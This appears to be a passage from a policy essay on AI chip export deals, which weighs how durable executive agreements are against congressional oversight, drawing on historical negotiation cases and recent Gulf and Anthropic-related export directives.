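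The Dutch restrictions on chipmaking equipment that Congress is demanding look like such a concession, but unlike each government at Bonn, the Dutch government seems to have no influential group at home that wants what foreigners are asking for. In a linked deal, the partner loses whatever it concedes, and it may be unable to recover that if the transfer stops. For example, a Chinese customer that has learned to do without Dutch machines might never buy them again.

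A negotiator can sometimes shape an offer to suit the people in the other country who must approve it. In 1977 the International Monetary Fund's demands for austerity in Italy angered unions and left-wing parties. The IMF's negotiator met with them and rewrote the proposal to emphasize long-term investment and recovery, while keeping the short-term demands. The Italian Communists supported the new version at first, but their support collapsed when the party's moderates and hardliners quarreled.

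### Objections to going around Congress

Executive deals are easy to reverse. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the November chip rule took effect three days after the Commerce Department filed it. The department gave the public no prior notice or chance to comment, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). In the earlier calculation, a yearly risk of 25 percent was enough to make the partner reject a promise of 10 units spread over ten years.

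Quick delivery partly protects a partner from a later president's reversal, since a president cannot easily recall chips already running in Abu Dhabi. A deal also creates companies that profit from it and will lobby the next president to keep it. Neither quick delivery nor lobbying protects a partner whose hosted access a future president wants to end. Carter's promise on oil prices survived a change of president because Ronald Reagan disliked price controls even more than Carter did, and abolished the remaining ones within days of taking office.

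Diplomats often prefer secrecy because publicity can shrink a win-set. Openness also does not guarantee success. Woodrow Wilson toured the country in 1919 to build support for the Treaty of Versailles, and the Senate still rejected it. But secrets tend to come out, as Roosevelt's promises to Britain did, and the discovery can do more damage than an open debate would have.

The Gulf deals have already raised this kind of suspicion. In September 2025 the New York Times reported that, two weeks before the chip agreement, an Emirati investment firm had agreed to use a digital currency from the Trump family's company in a $2 billion transaction. The newspaper found no evidence that one deal was made in exchange for the other, and the White House denied any connection. A future Congress or president could still cite the overlap as a reason to reopen the chip agreement.

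The June order to Anthropic caused confusion because the government never published it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says this left companies and the public uninformed about the threat. A president could reduce the risk of similar confusion by keeping the negotiations confidential but publishing the terms before they take effect. Khawam sees a similar benefit in notifying Congress of arms sales, because it gives journalists and citizens a specific decision to debate.

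The most serious objection is that a president who avoids Congress may commit the country to something its elected representatives would reject. Defenders of export licenses have a good answer. Khawam points out that Congress has used its power over foreign commerce to pass four comprehensive laws since 1949 that delegate control over exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. A president who grants a license under those laws is using power that Congress gave him and can take back.

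That answer has limits, because Congress delegated the power to license exports so that officials could judge whether particular ones were safe. It did not consider whether a president should use licenses to reward other countries for closing their AI programs, and it can take the power back only by passing a law that the president may veto. In a 1952 case about President Truman's seizure of steel mills, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when he acts with Congress's authorization, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he defies its will. By that standard, selling chips to an ally under existing law is easy to defend, but using licenses to replace a payment that Congress had just voted down would be much harder to justify, even if each license was legal.

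Congress could vote once, in advance, on which partners may receive which kinds of transfer and how much of each. The president could then work out the details without another vote. He might get less than he could have arranged alone, but a partner's parliament could read the limits before voting to close anything.
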